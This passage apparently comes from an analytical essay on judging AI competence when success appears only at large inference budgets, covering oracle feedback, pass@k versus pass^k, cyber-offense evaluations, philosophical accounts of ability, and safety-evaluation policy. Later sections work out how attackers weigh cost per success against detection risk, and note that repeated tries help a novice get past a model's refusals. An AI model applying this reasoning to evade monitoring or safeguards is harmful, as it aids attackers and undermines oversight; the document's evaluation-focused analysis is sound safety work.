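Newer models solved more tasks on every test, and they were more reliable on all but one. These gains are evidence of competence, because making more attempts would not by itself raise the success rate per run.

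The table may understate newer models' efficiency savings on any given task, because these models solve harder tasks, which usually take more tokens. On the security puzzles, however, the saving shrank rather than grew, from about 75% to 60%, when the researchers compared only the 27 puzzles within every model's reach. AISI also found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the test.

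### What oracle feedback adds

Models answered about 24% of the questions from Humanity's Last Exam correctly on their first submission. Further submissions added 9 points without feedback and 25 points with it, which brought the score to about 50%. McFadyen and colleagues found smaller differences on the other tests:

| Test | Gain from resubmitting, no feedback | Gain with oracle feedback |
|---|---|---|
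| Humanity's Last Exam | 9.3 points | 25.2 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 12.7 points | 16.0 points |
| HealthBench | 12.7 points | 15.7 points |
| TerminalBench | 8.4 points | 12.4 points |
| FrontierMath | 5.3 points | 7.5 points |

Only the first two differences were statistically clear. On Humanity's Last Exam, nearly every run without feedback ended because the model kept repeating an answer. With feedback, the model could rule out a wrong answer and try another. Most of the gain came over the first 13 submissions. The researchers removed the multiple-choice questions so that the models could not run through the options. Still, much of the gain came from many short attempts checked by an accurate grader, which someone with a real open question does not have.

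Even the 9 points without feedback may overstate what the models could do alone. A run counted as a success if any of its submissions was correct, so the evaluators were still using their answer key to select the correct one. When the researchers scored only the first or last submission, success rates fell on most tests, but not on SWE-Bench Pro, where models that found a correct answer kept it.

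False positives explain very little of the gain on Humanity's Last Exam. The AI judge accepted one of 2,186 wrong answers when the researchers checked it against two stronger models.

An attacker can usually see whether an attack worked, so a model that uses this feedback in a test would often have it in a real attack too. In AISI's puzzles, models learned only whether they had succeeded and got no credit for partial progress.

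### One long run or ten short ones

McFadyen and colleagues also compared one long run with ten shorter runs with the same total token budget, counting a task as solved if any run succeeded. At the largest budgets, splitting the budget across ten runs raised the average score on Humanity's Last Exam from 42% to 61%, and the FrontierMath average only from 62.5% to 65.3%.

Splitting a smaller budget could make results worse. On Humanity's Last Exam, ten short runs beat one long run once the total budget reached about 219,000 tokens. On SWE-Bench Pro, this took at least 23 million tokens, because each short run needed enough tokens to finish the work. Newer models generally gained less from splitting. On FrontierMath, three of the six models, all newer ones, did worse with ten short runs than with one long run.

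HealthBench showed the largest gain from splitting, from 50% to 78%, but the judge's scores were noisy, so lucky grading may explain part of the gain. The researchers argue that the noise cancels out because errors in both directions were about equally common. That is true of an average score, but not when one lucky score out of ten is enough for success.

### The cost of each success

Irregular judges whether an attack is affordable by its cost per success, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeeded. AISI and Irregular calculated this figure at many budgets. On difficult tasks, the cost per success first fell as the budget grew, then rose.

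For example, suppose tokens cost 20 cents per million, and each of 100 runs stops when it succeeds or reaches the limit.

| Limit per run (tokens) | Total cost | Successes | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 million | $40 | 1 | $40 |
| 10 million | $190 | 20 | $9.50 |
| 50 million | $800 | 30 | $27 |

The lowest limit stops almost every run before it can succeed. The highest limit allows more successes, but it also means spending money on long runs in which the model is stuck or has already made a fatal mistake. AISI suggests setting the budget at the low point of the curve. In the example, that would be 10 million tokens, which would miss the last ten successes. Those cost $61 each, far more than the average, but a determined attacker might be willing to pay that.

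The cost can also fall without any improvement in skill. AISI compared Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro on puzzles that both solved every time, and found that Opus cost $12.50 per puzzle and DeepSeek $0.28. A 100-million-token run of the network exercise cost about $85 with Opus and $1.19 with DeepSeek, but Opus got further.

Newer models do not always lower the cost either. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that each success with that OpenAI model cost about the same as with GPT-5.5, or slightly more. In Irregular's later *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, however, the newer model solved 86 of 226 challenges on real software and hardware, up from 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Its successful runs were also much cheaper when Irregular assumed the same price per token for both models, so the saving did not come from cheaper tokens. Neither model solved any challenge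 in the hardest group.

### A better-defended network

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports results from a harder simulated network than The Last Ones, with stronger security and no way in deliberately left by its designers. AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards for the test, so the results do not show what an ordinary user could do with the models.

The costs and times come from Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*:

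| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

These runs were long and fairly expensive, but luck is unlikely to explain the results. If GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate were 78%, it would have had only about a 5% chance of succeeding 12 times in a row, so its true rate is probably higher. The evidence for GPT-6 Astra is slightly weaker because its total leaves out any runs that did not finish.

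GPT-6.2 Astra also cost about 60% less than its predecessor, so its success did not depend on spending more. It still needed a large budget. Every run eventually succeeded, but AISI would have recorded at least half as failures if it had stopped them after 15 hours.

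## Four accounts of competence tested on the cases

A shorter time limit would have lowered GPT-6.2 Astra's score without changing the model. Whether the limit would have hidden the model's competence, or the extra hours were part of what made it competent, depends on what competence is. Philosophers and AI researchers have offered four kinds of account, based on whether a system would succeed if it tried, how it reaches its answers, how many resources it uses to reach them, and how regularly it gets them right.

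### Succeeding when it tries

Harding and Sharadin (2024) propose in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* that a model can do something if it would reliably succeed when it tried. Philosophers have long explained human abilities this way. Someone who can swim would swim if she tried, and she still has the ability on dry land.

Harding and Sharadin avoid assuming that models have intentions by counting a model as trying to do a task when the best explanation of its output is that it is aiming at that task. They suggest a test. Suppose a model answers 57 when someone asks for 23 + 34. If it is really adding, changing 23 to 24 should change its answer, and writing "plus" instead of the symbol should not. A model whose user has told it to answer 57 to every question also gets this sum right, but it fails the first check.

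The test also rules out lucky guesses. Harding and Sharadin imagine a model called UNIFORM that picks every token at random. It has some chance of writing a correct proof of a hard theorem, but it fails the test because its output doesn't depend on the question. The list of common answers that beat the Pythia models on MATH also fails, because it is the same for every problem.

Harding and Sharadin require success only under some set of background conditions. They do not discuss inference budgets by name, but their examples suggest how to treat them. They imagine testing whether a man can tell Ming vases from forgeries, and they count the lighting and the time he gets with each vase as background conditions. A token limit on a single attempt seems much like that time limit. But when the software around a model becomes very complex, for example by chaining many model calls together, they think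 the combination is better regarded as a new model. In general, they treat a feature as part of the model to the extent that evaluators hold it fixed in every test.

Evaluators vary budgets, so by this rule a budget is a condition. The definition would grant abilities far too easily if the checker were also a condition. If UNIFORM kept writing until a perfect checker accepted an answer, the pair would eventually answer any question whose answer is short enough to type. This would take an absurd number of tries, but the definition sets no limit. The pair's final answers would also pass the test for trying, because they would change with the question. It is more sensible to treat UNIFORM and the checker together as a new system with an ability that UNIFORM lacks.

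A similar distinction applies to real cases. Claude Mythos Preview's budget of 100 million tokens per run of the network exercise was a condition, like Kevin's time with a vase. The judge that checked 10,000 programs per problem for o1-ioi did part of the work, so the score of 362 measures the model and the judge together. The distinction is less clear for GPT-6 Astra on the olympiad problems, where much of the search may take place inside one long attempt that the model directs.

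Harding and Sharadin also allow for abilities that are specific to a particular setting. If a coding agent will get one run and no hidden tests when deployed, evaluators should ask what it can do under those conditions. A claim that a model can do a task is therefore incomplete without the budget and the source of the feedback.

### How the answer comes about

Harding and Sharadin's test looks at behavior, though they accept that evaluators may sometimes need to look inside a model. The philosopher Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), argued that behavior can never settle the matter alone. His target was the Turing test, in which a judge holds typed conversations with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which. He thought a machine could pass without any intelligence:

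1. People can type only a finite number of different conversations in an hour.
2. A very large team could in principle list every conversation in which one side's replies are sensible.
3. A machine could store the list. After each remark from the judge, it would find a stored conversation that began the same way and type the next line.
4. The machine would reply sensibly to anything, yet it would have "the intelligence of a toaster," because the people who wrote the list did all the thinking.

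The list Block's machine needs could not physically exist. A text of 1,000 characters drawn from 30 symbols can take 30^1000 forms, or about 10^1477. Block estimated that an hour of conversation could take about 10^1500 forms, more than the number of particles in the universe. He replied that he was refuting a definition of intelligence, so the machine only had to be logically possible.

The computer scientist Stuart Shieber (2006), in *Does the Turing Test Demonstrate Intelligence or Not?*, grants that the machine is conceivable and turns its size into a test. He adds to the definition that a system must manage without storage that grows exponentially with the length of the conversation. A table that covers every conversation of n bits needs about 2^n entries. Physicists' estimates suggest that the universe can hold about 10^120 bits, which Shieber rounds up to 10^200 for safety. The longest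 conversation that a table could cover is then:

n = log₂(10^200) ≈ 664 bits

English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit of information. Less than a minute of conversation would therefore expose any machine that relied on a stored table.

Shieber also calculates how quickly repeated testing rules out luck. If a machine would reply sensibly in fewer than half of all possible conversations, the chance that it does so in more than three-quarters of 1,000 randomly chosen conversations is below about one in 10^27. A test score supports the same kind of conclusion only if the questions are a fair sample of new ones and every failure counts. Pass@k doesn't meet the second condition, because it counts a problem as solved if any of k attempts succeeds.

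Aaronson, whose conjecture PSI's system proved, discusses the table in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011). Some critics of the example say a compact program that produced the same conversation would be quite different from the table, because nobody could explain its success without supposing that it represented concepts and could learn and reason. Aaronson finds this idea extremely interesting, since it would make efficiency part of what separates a mind from a mindless device, but he declines to say whether it is right.

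McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, doubts even that the table would be stupid. He estimates that it would need about 10^17,500 entries. If people wrote them, the table would only relay their intelligence, like a recording. But the table could also be made from a program that thought like a person, if one existed. Programmers often speed up code by "unrolling" a loop, or writing out its repeated steps in full. Repeatedly applying such changes to the program for every possible hour of conversation would eventually produce the table, and McDermott sees no point along the way at which the intelligence would disappear.

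One weakness of this reply is that filling in the table would require working out in advance what the program would say in every conversation. Arguably, the program did the thinking then, just as the human writers did in Block's version. Still, McDermott makes it harder to dismiss a system merely because its final step is simple.

Real search has little in common with the table. McDermott points out that a chess program looks ahead and evaluates positions, while the table does neither. A chess table with one stored reply for each possible sequence of an opponent's moves would need about 30^40, or 10^59, entries for a 40-move game. Deep Blue, at its average speed in the match and with three minutes per move, would have examined only about a trillion positions in such a game. AlphaCode's million programs were also a tiny sample of the roughly 10^989 ways to type 500 characters. Both systems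 needed a way to focus on promising candidates.

But parts of a real system can work like the table. While Deep Blue followed its book of openings, its moves showed the chess skill of the grandmasters who had prepared the book. Likewise, when a model recites memorized answers to a test, the answers show the skill of whoever worked them out.

Block considers whether exponential growth could mark a process as unintelligent. He cites the AI pioneers Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, who thought the job of intelligence was to keep search from growing exponentially. Block points out that if an intelligent system must avoid such growth entirely, people may not qualify, because human thinking may only postpone it until a problem gets too long. But if postponing it is enough, a cleverly compressed table might qualify too.

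Deep Blue's pruning reduced the factor by which each extra half-move multiplied the work, but the work still grew exponentially. It seems more useful to ask how steeply the work grows than whether a system avoids exponential growth altogether. By this measure, the typing monkey searches blindly, Deep Blue searched selectively, and AISI's agents seem to work through a task in steps, since their token use grew roughly in line with the task's length.

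The process account is hard to apply directly, because outsiders rarely see the process. Chollet could only guess how the o3 preview worked, and OpenAI and Google said little about their olympiad systems. Block also doesn't describe what intelligent processing is, saying only that his machine lacks a certain "richness."

### How much the answer costs

Newell and Simon's remark also expresses the efficiency account, on which a competent system reaches its result without wasteful search. Chollet's definition applies a similar idea to learning. On this account, competence is a matter of degree. If two systems get the same score under the same conditions, the one that needed fewer resources is better at the task.

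Falling prices look like a convenient measure of this, but a price combines several things:

cost per success = (tokens per try × price per token) / chance of success per try

The price per token depends on the size of the model, hardware, competition and how much profit a company wants. In the introduction's example, each try cost two cents and one in 10,000 succeeded, so a correct answer cost $200 on average. A sixteenfold drop to $12.50 could come entirely from cheaper tokens, or from a better model that succeeds once in 625 tries. With a limit of 100 tries, the old model would find a correct answer about 1% of the time and the better one about 15%.

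Chess gives the clearest evidence because researchers counted positions instead of dollars, and cheaper chips cannot explain why Stockfish 8 needed to search so few positions. The ARC-AGI evidence is mixed because cheaper tokens may account for most of the fall in price since the o3 preview's six-sample run. In AISI's tests, DeepSeek's model was far cheaper than Claude Opus 4.5 but did not get as far in the network exercise, so its lower price did not mean greater skill.

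A large fall in the computation needed for a result also makes the first system to achieve it look less skilled, because much of its search turns out to have been unnecessary. But the early success looks more important, because other systems soon matched it with much less computation. It can therefore be right to call the same result both "just brute force" and a breakthrough.

Anyone who calls a system efficient also has to specify which resources they are counting. Block's machine would answer almost instantly if it could find the right entry quickly, but, as Shieber notes, it would need exponential storage. Google DeepMind's chess network plays without looking ahead, but measuring only the computation per move leaves out the enormous amount of Stockfish analysis used to train it. Counting that analysis makes the network look far less efficient, but the network is still not a lookup table,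 since it could also solve unfamiliar puzzles.

### Regular success and recognizing the right answer

On the reliability account, a competent system must succeed regularly and know which of its answers are right. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) includes regular success in its definition of capability. It uses two thresholds to sort tasks by a model's chance of solving them. The model has almost no chance on tasks below the lower threshold, is still learning those in between, and has a stable capability rather than lucky guesses on those above the upper one. The upper threshold can be any positive probability up to 1, so someone still has to decide how much reliability is enough.

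A measure called pass^k makes the demand stricter as k grows. It is the probability that all k tries succeed, whereas pass@k requires only one success. For independent tries with success rate p:

pass^k = p^k

| Chance that one try succeeds | pass@8 | pass^8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | over 99.9% | 92.3% |
| 0.9 | over 99.9% | 43.0% |
| 0.5 | 99.6% | 0.4% |
| 0.1 | 57.0% | under 0.1% |

A system that succeeds nine times out of ten scores nearly 100% on pass@8, which requires one success in eight tries, but has only a 43% chance of succeeding on all eight. The difference matters to anyone who has to run the same task every day.

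An evaluator with c successes in n attempts can estimate pass^k as C(c, k) / C(n, k), the share of groups of k attempts in which every attempt succeeded. Mythos Preview finished AISI's network exercise in 3 of 10 attempts, which gives a pass^2 of about 7% and a pass@2 of 53%. The later version finished in 6 of 10, which gives 33% and 87%. These estimates are rough because there were so few attempts.

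Like pass@k, pass^k depends on how success varies between problems. Suppose two systems both score 90% with one try. If the first solves every problem 90% of the time, its pass^8 is 43%, while if the second always solves 90% of the problems and never solves the rest, its pass^8 is 90%. Users may find the second system easier to work with, because they can learn which problems not to give it.

Recognizing the right answer is a separate skill from producing it. If a system gets 90 questions out of 100 right but cannot tell which ten it got wrong, someone has to check all 100. A system that answers only 60, gets them all right and declines the rest may be more useful. o1-ioi did poorly by this standard, since its selection method recovered only about a quarter of the points lost by choosing at random. OpenAI's 2025 olympiad model did better, since it had no automatic checker to pick out its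 good proofs.

Good recognition can also make up for a low success rate. Suppose a system finds a proof once in 10,000 tries, has Lean check every attempt, and submits only what Lean accepts. Its pass^2 is one in 100 million, and it can't be relied on to submit anything, but the proofs it does submit are almost never wrong.

For research, occasional success may be all anyone can ask. A mathematician who fails on 19 open problems and solves the twentieth is not incompetent. Harding and Sharadin let the required level of reliability vary with the ability, which seems right. The standard for fixing ordinary software bugs should be high because competent engineers fix them reliably.

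### Comparing people and machines fairly

A human standard is only useful if the comparison is fair. Cognitive scientists distinguish competence from performance, which is what someone does on a given occasion. A student who fails an exam because of a fever may know the subject well. Firestone (2020) applies this distinction to machines in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, asking when a difference in behavior reflects a deep difference in ability and when it is only superficial.

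Harding and Sharadin cite Firestone to argue that identical conditions can hold one side back more than the other, so a fair test may have to give each side different conditions. They mention a finding that language models did significantly better on Chollet's original puzzles when researchers changed how the input was split into tokens. How text is split into tokens has little to do with working out a puzzle's rule, just as bad lighting has little to do with knowledge of vases.

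A comparison can also be unfair because it idealizes people. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* warns against "anthropofabulation," the habit of scoring machines against an inflated idea of human competence. For example, dismissing an olympiad score because the system made 50 submissions per problem overlooks the fact that students are also allowed 50.

But fairness justifies only some kinds of help. More time, or a harness that preserves a model's earlier reasoning, removes an obstacle to using a skill, while an answer key that picks out the one correct attempt supplies part of the skill. Similarly, a student who gets an extra hour has still solved the problem alone, but one whose teacher marks 10,000 answers and keeps the best has not. Thousands of parallel attempts are harder to classify. They seem fair if the system chooses among them itself and nobody presents the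 result as one contestant's work.

### The seven cases side by side

The table takes one example from each case.

| Case | Better than guessing? | Source of the verifier | Reliability | Fall in cost | Transfer to new problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess: Deep Blue | Yes | Its own evaluation function, set mostly by its designers | Won one match, 3.5–2.5 | Stockfish 8 needed less than 1/150,000 of the positions | New positions, but only in chess |
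| Programming: o1-ioi with 10,000 submissions | Yes | The contest judge | 213 points with 50 submissions, against 362 | o3 scored more from 1,024 samples | Yes, to new contest problems |
| Small models: Pythia-160M on MATH | No | The answer key | 0.27% with one try | Not measured | Solved nothing on CodeContests |
| Imperfect checkers: weak models on HumanEval | Yes | Incomplete unit tests | Limited by false positives | Not measured | Some accepted programs failed fuller tests |
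| ARC-AGI: o3 preview with 1,024 samples | Yes | Puzzle examples; method of final choice unknown | 75.7% with six samples | About 228,000 times lower in 19 months | Released o3 scored below 3% on ARC-AGI-2 |
| Mathematics: the Aaronson-Ambainis proof | Yes | Lean | Unknown, since PSI reported one success | Unknown | One proof cannot show it |
| Cyber: GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy | Yes | The simulated network's responses | 12 of 12 runs | About 60% below GPT-6 Astra | Shown only on a simulated network |

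The four accounts agree about the clearest cases. Pythia-160M's 57% on MATH is poor evidence of competence under any account, because a list of common answers did better with a tenth as many tries. GPT-6.2 Astra does well under all four, as far as outsiders can judge. It succeeded every time, at a lower cost than its predecessor, on a task too long for lucky guessing.

The four accounts disagree about Deep Blue. The conditional account supports calling it competent, because it chose its own moves under match rules and its choices depended on the position. The reliability account does too, though six games are a small sample. The efficiency account ranks it far below later programs. The process account allows either verdict, because Deep Blue was nothing like Block's lookup table, but someone who thinks chess skill requires human-like selectivity could call it unskilled.

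o1-ioi's score of 362 divides them differently. On the process account, it deserves considerable credit, since the model wrote working programs that nobody could plausibly have guessed. On the reliability account, it deserves little, because the system could not tell which programs worked. The conditional account credits the model and the judge as a pair. These verdicts are compatible, because one concerns how the good programs came about, another concerns what a user without the judge would receive, and the last concerns a larger system. A headline that reports only "gold medal level" leaves readers to guess which of them it means.

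The o3 preview's expensive run looks worst on the efficiency account, since each additional puzzle it solved cost about $38,000. But the six-sample run had already solved three-quarters of the unpublished puzzles, which is fairly good evidence that the system can regularly solve puzzles of that kind. The released o3 failed on ARC-AGI-2, though, so the ability is better described as competence at ARC-AGI-1 than as competence at solving unfamiliar puzzles in general.

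Whether the Aaronson-Ambainis proof shows competence depends on how one describes the task. PSI's system succeeded if the task was to prove that conjecture. But if the task is to prove open conjectures of similar difficulty, both the conditional and the reliability accounts require a success rate, which is unknown.

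## How safety evaluations should treat capability that appears only at very large budgets

A safety evaluator wants to know what anyone could obtain from a model, including an attacker willing to fail 999 times for one success. A success rate of one in 1,000 may be enough for that attacker, even though it would be almost useless to a company that buys the model to fix software bugs and cares how often it succeeds on the first try.

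Evaluators who ignore rare successes will miss attacks that a patient criminal could carry out. Counting every rare success, however, would lead them to rate every model as dangerous, since even a program that types at random would eventually write a working attack.

### Reasons to count rare successes

Some attackers have large budgets, and McFadyen and colleagues argue that the high-budget end of a capability curve shows what well-resourced actors could achieve, while the low-budget end shows what people with little money could do. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds in 5% of attempts with 2 million tokens and in 30% with 50 million. An evaluator who stopped at 2 million tokens would miss the higher success rate, which might warrant stronger safeguards.

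Costs also fall. At the fourfold yearly decline that Ord estimates, an attack that costs $10,000 today would cost $2,500 in a year and about $160 in three years. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) describes how the cost could drop even faster. Developers can train a new model to give directly the answers that an older model reached only through heavy computation, and then repeat the process. DeepMind did this with AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself Go. The program reached an estimated rating of 5,185 with search, and its neural network alone reached 3,055, which is still professional level. Ord noted in 2025 that no company had yet been seen to do this successfully with language models.

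An expensive capability can also give early warning. Ord points out that if the first human-level systems depend on heavy inference compute, they may cost more than human workers for a while. Policymakers and safety researchers could then study these systems before they transform the economy, but only if somebody pays for the expensive tests.

Other harms can occur without a determined attacker, because ordinary use involves so many queries. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) compares typical safety tests, which use hundreds to thousands of queries, with the billions that models answer every day. If a model does something dangerous once in a million queries, a test of 1,000 queries has about a 0.1% chance of catching it, while a billion queries would produce about 1,000 cases.

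### Reasons not to count them all

Large budgets create false alarms, most obviously on multiple-choice tests, where a few guesses usually include the right answer. False alarms matter because companies attach consequences to test results. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) commits the company to halting further development of a model that reaches its highest risk level, Critical, until it has specified adequate safeguards. If a single success in a million tries required such a halt, a company would often stop work on models that pose no practical danger, and it might soon abandon the rule.

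Ruling out rare successes is also expensive. If a model fails a task every time, an evaluator needs about 3,000 runs to be 95% confident that the true success rate is below one in 1,000. At about $10 a run, the average cost AISI reported for its long cyber runs, that would cost $30,000 for one task and about $2.1 million per model for all 71 security puzzles that McFadyen and colleagues analyzed.

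Finally, an evaluator may give the model help that an attacker would lack, such as the oracle feedback that raised scores on Humanity's Last Exam.

### Three conditions for a practical danger

These arguments conflict less than they seem to, because they apply to different situations. If someone is deliberately using a model to cause harm, a rare success is a practical danger only under three conditions:

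1. The user can recognize a success.
2. Failures are cheap and go unnoticed.
3. The total price is within the user's reach.

An attacker can usually tell when a hack has worked, but often can't tell whether instructions for making a chemical or biological weapon are right, because correct instructions may look much like wrong ones to a reader without expertise. Suppose a model writes 1,000 sets of instructions and only one is right. A novice who tests them in random order will need about 500 tests on average, each of which uses materials and time and risks injury or arrest. An expert who can spot 99% of the wrong ones by reading them has about 11 left to test. Heavy sampling is therefore most useful to people who already know enough to judge the results.

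How much weight an evaluator should give to results from many samples depends on which threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is being tested. One threshold concerns individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds who want to make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons. Here an evaluator should give most weight to how often a single answer is right. Another concerns well-resourced teams that want to develop new kinds, such as a program with millions of dollars and support from recent PhDs. Results from many samples are more relevant for such a team, because its members could discard many of the bad answers.

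A novice trying to get around a model's safeguards can see when the model stops refusing, even without knowing whether its answer is correct. Repeated attempts are therefore more useful to the novice for getting past a refusal than for finding a correct answer that the model rarely gives. An evaluator who measures only how often the model complies will overstate the danger from a model whose answers are usually wrong.

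If an AI agent accidentally deletes a company's files once in a million tasks, the damage happens even if nobody can pick that run out from the others. For harms like this, evaluators should count every failure, however rare, and multiply the failure rate by the expected number of uses.

An attacker with a copy of a program can look for flaws in private, where a failed attempt only uses up computation. Repeated attempts on a live network may alert its defenders. If the attacker uses a company's service to run the model, the company may also notice thousands of suspicious requests. Nobody monitors an open-weight model, which users can download and run on their own machines. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that open-weight models were six to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber security. A capability that depends on thousands of suspicious attempts may therefore be fairly safe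 while only monitored models have it, but much less safe about half a year later, when open-weight models may have caught up.

To judge whether the price is affordable, an evaluator needs to know who the attacker is and what the alternatives cost. OpenAI considers alternatives when it chooses which risks to track, and one of its criteria is that nobody could already cause the harm with the tools of about 2021 at the same scale, with the same kind of attacker, or at the same cost. If a criminal can hire a specialist for $5,000, a model that does the same work for $10,000 adds little. It adds much more if no specialist would agree to do the work.

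### What detection does to the odds

An example shows how much the condition about failures matters. Suppose a model succeeds at an attack once in 1,000 tries, each try costs $10, and the attacker can tell immediately whether it worked. A success costs $10,000 on average. An attacker who wants a 90% chance of success must plan for about 2,300 tries, or $23,000, because 1 − 0.999^2,300 ≈ 0.90. Many criminal groups could afford that.

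Now suppose each try also carries a 1% risk of a detection that ends the whole effort. The attacker continues until a try either succeeds or is detected. If p is the chance of success on one try and d is the chance of detection, then the chance that a given try ends the effort is p + d − pd. The attacker's overall chance of success is therefore:

p / (p + d − pd) = 0.001 / 0.01099 ≈ 9%

Extra money no longer helps, because the effort ends after 91 tries on average, when the attacker has spent only about $910. The table shows the chance of success, with no limit on spending, for other values of p and d.

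| Chance that one try succeeds | Average cost of a success | Detection risk 0.1% | Detection risk 1% | Detection risk 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | $10,000 | 50% | 9% | 1% |
| 0.01 | $1,000 | 91% | 50% | 9% |
| 0.1 | $100 | 99% | 92% | 53% |

Without detection, a rich attacker could eventually succeed in any of these rows. With a 1% risk of detection, the attacker's chance depends heavily on the model's reliability. An evaluator concerned about attacks on well-defended networks therefore needs to know, like a buyer, how often a single attempt works. For attacks that someone can prepare in private, the cost per success is more informative.

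The example assumes that detection ends the attacker's effort. If it only closes the attacker's account, the attacker can open another. A success still takes 1,000 tries on average, during which the attacker loses about ten accounts. At $50 per account, this adds only $500 to the $10,000 cost. Detection gives real protection if it leads to an arrest or if the defenders repair the weakness being attacked.

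### How large budgets weaken training thresholds

Many AI rules apply only to models trained with more than a certain amount of computation, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), or single arithmetic steps. The European Union's AI Act sets the threshold at 10^25 FLOP, and California's SB 53 sets it at 10^26. Ord argues that heavy use of inference compute weakens such rules, because a model below the threshold may then perform like one above it.

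Ord's example is a model trained with 10^24 FLOP that performs like one trained with 10^27 when it uses 10,000 times the usual inference compute. This assumes that each tenfold increase in inference compute improves performance about as much as a 5.6-fold increase in training compute, which is within the range of 3 to 10 that he takes from earlier research by Epoch AI. The same research found that gains often level off after inference compute grows by a few factors of ten, so a 10,000-fold increase may achieve less than the example suggests.

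If an ordinary answer costs one cent, an answer that uses 10,000 times the computation costs $100. No company could afford that increase for every user, but someone with only a few important questions could.

Inference scaling can reduce the danger from stolen models in some cases and increase it in others. If running a model well takes an enormous amount of computation, a thief who wants to sell access to millions of customers gains less from stealing it, since computation would still be the main expense. Open-weight models are likewise less valuable for large-scale use. But Ord notes that an actor who wants information about a chemical or biological weapon needs good performance on only a few tasks. When performance rises with inference compute, more models become good enough for that actor, which increases the risk in some of the cases that most worry safety evaluators.

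Ord still sees a use for training thresholds because the most capable models will probably be those with a lot of training, and they benefit from inference compute too. He suggests that regulators could add a lower threshold, such as 10^24 FLOP, for models trained to use large amounts of inference, though this would complicate the rules and make the cutoff less clear. Regulators could also rely more on tests of what models can do with large inference budgets. According to Ord, the AI Act allows the EU to designate a model as risky because of its capabilities, but SB 53 does not. Testing capabilities directly seems better for the rare, expensive tasks in his argument, though regulators would still have to decide how large a budget to test.

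### What companies and the EU require

Anthropic's original 2023 policy referred to using 1% of compute for elicitation and to a sixfold safety margin for improvement between evaluations. In October 2024, Anthropic replaced these numerical rules with more general requirements that evaluators match the effort potential adversaries would make and estimate informally how much further scaling and research would improve the results. It explained that new research can make specific methods outdated.

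The company also found it hard to follow its own rules. Anthropic (2026) reports on its policy page that some of its evaluations before October 2024 lacked basic methods such as best-of-n. It thought the risk of a serious underestimate was low and began to track such gaps. It also admitted that its techniques could not give confident predictions about the sixfold buffer, which provides little protection if nobody can tell whether a model is inside it.

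The current version of the policy, 3.4, took effect in July 2026 and sets no inference budget for evaluations, but calls for developers to make a strong argument that the risk is low. Cost still matters because some of the policy's thresholds include it. For example, Anthropic will consider its threshold for automated AI research met if its models can replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times a competitive cost. A model that could do this at 100 times the human cost would miss this test, but at Ord's rate of decline its cost would fall within the limit in about two years and two months. The threshold's second test, based on a dramatic acceleration of AI progress, has no cost limit.

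OpenAI states the more ambitious aim of measuring the "full extent" of a model's capabilities. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* quotes the company as treating the result of any one-time elicitation as a lower bound. This is sound when more effort might raise the score. But the full extent has no natural limit if evaluators can keep adding tries, so they need some idea of a realistic attacker to know when to stop. Anthropic's 2024 wording about matching adversaries was more useful here, although evaluators still had to guess who the adversaries would be and what they could spend.

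OpenAI has also acted without conclusive proof of a capability. Its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (August 2026) announced that, after internal evaluations and expert assessments, the company "cannot rule out" critical cyber capabilities in its upcoming Astra model. This standard puts the burden of proof on the claim that a model is safe. It is sensible when scores are still rising at the end of a test, but it makes false alarms more likely.

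An EU code of practice details what the AI Act requires for the most advanced models. Ord reports that the code requires developers to account for inference compute. They therefore can't judge a reasoning model only by its quick answers, but the requirement alone does not determine whether an evaluator should stop at $100 or $1 million.

### Forecasting what small tests miss

Nobody can run every test a billion times, so researchers have tried to predict rare outputs from much smaller samples. Jones and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic, start from the fact that a harmless answer doesn't show how likely the same query is to produce a harmful one. That chance, which they call the query's elicitation probability, might be one in 100 or one in a billion. Most of the risk often comes from the few queries with the highest elicitation probabilities.

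Their method tracks how the highest probabilities of a harmful answer grow as the number of queries increases. Suppose that the most dangerous of 100 queries has a 10^−8 chance of producing a harmful answer, and the most dangerous of 1,000 has a 10^−4 chance. The exponent has halved, from −8 to −4. If it halves again with each tenfold increase in queries, the most dangerous of 10,000 will have a 1% chance, and the most dangerous of 100,000 about 10%. An evaluator who ran each of the first 1,000 queries once would almost certainly have seen no harmful answers. In practice, the researchers transform the probabilities so that this pattern becomes a straight line, then fit a line to the ten highest.

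They tested the method on requests for instructions for making dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to predict the risk at 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across a wider range of sample sizes, 72% of forecasts for the most dangerous query were that close. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they make a developer think a model is safer than it is.

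With a tenfold margin of error, a forecast of 1% could mean anything from 0.1% to 10%. In the detection example, that is the difference between an attacker who will probably fail and one who will probably succeed. The forecasts also depend heavily on which queries are sampled, and they assume that later queries will resemble the tested ones, which may not be true if attackers learn from their failures. Most of the tests measured harm as the probability of a particular sentence or keyword, so the results don't show how often a novice would get instructions that work.

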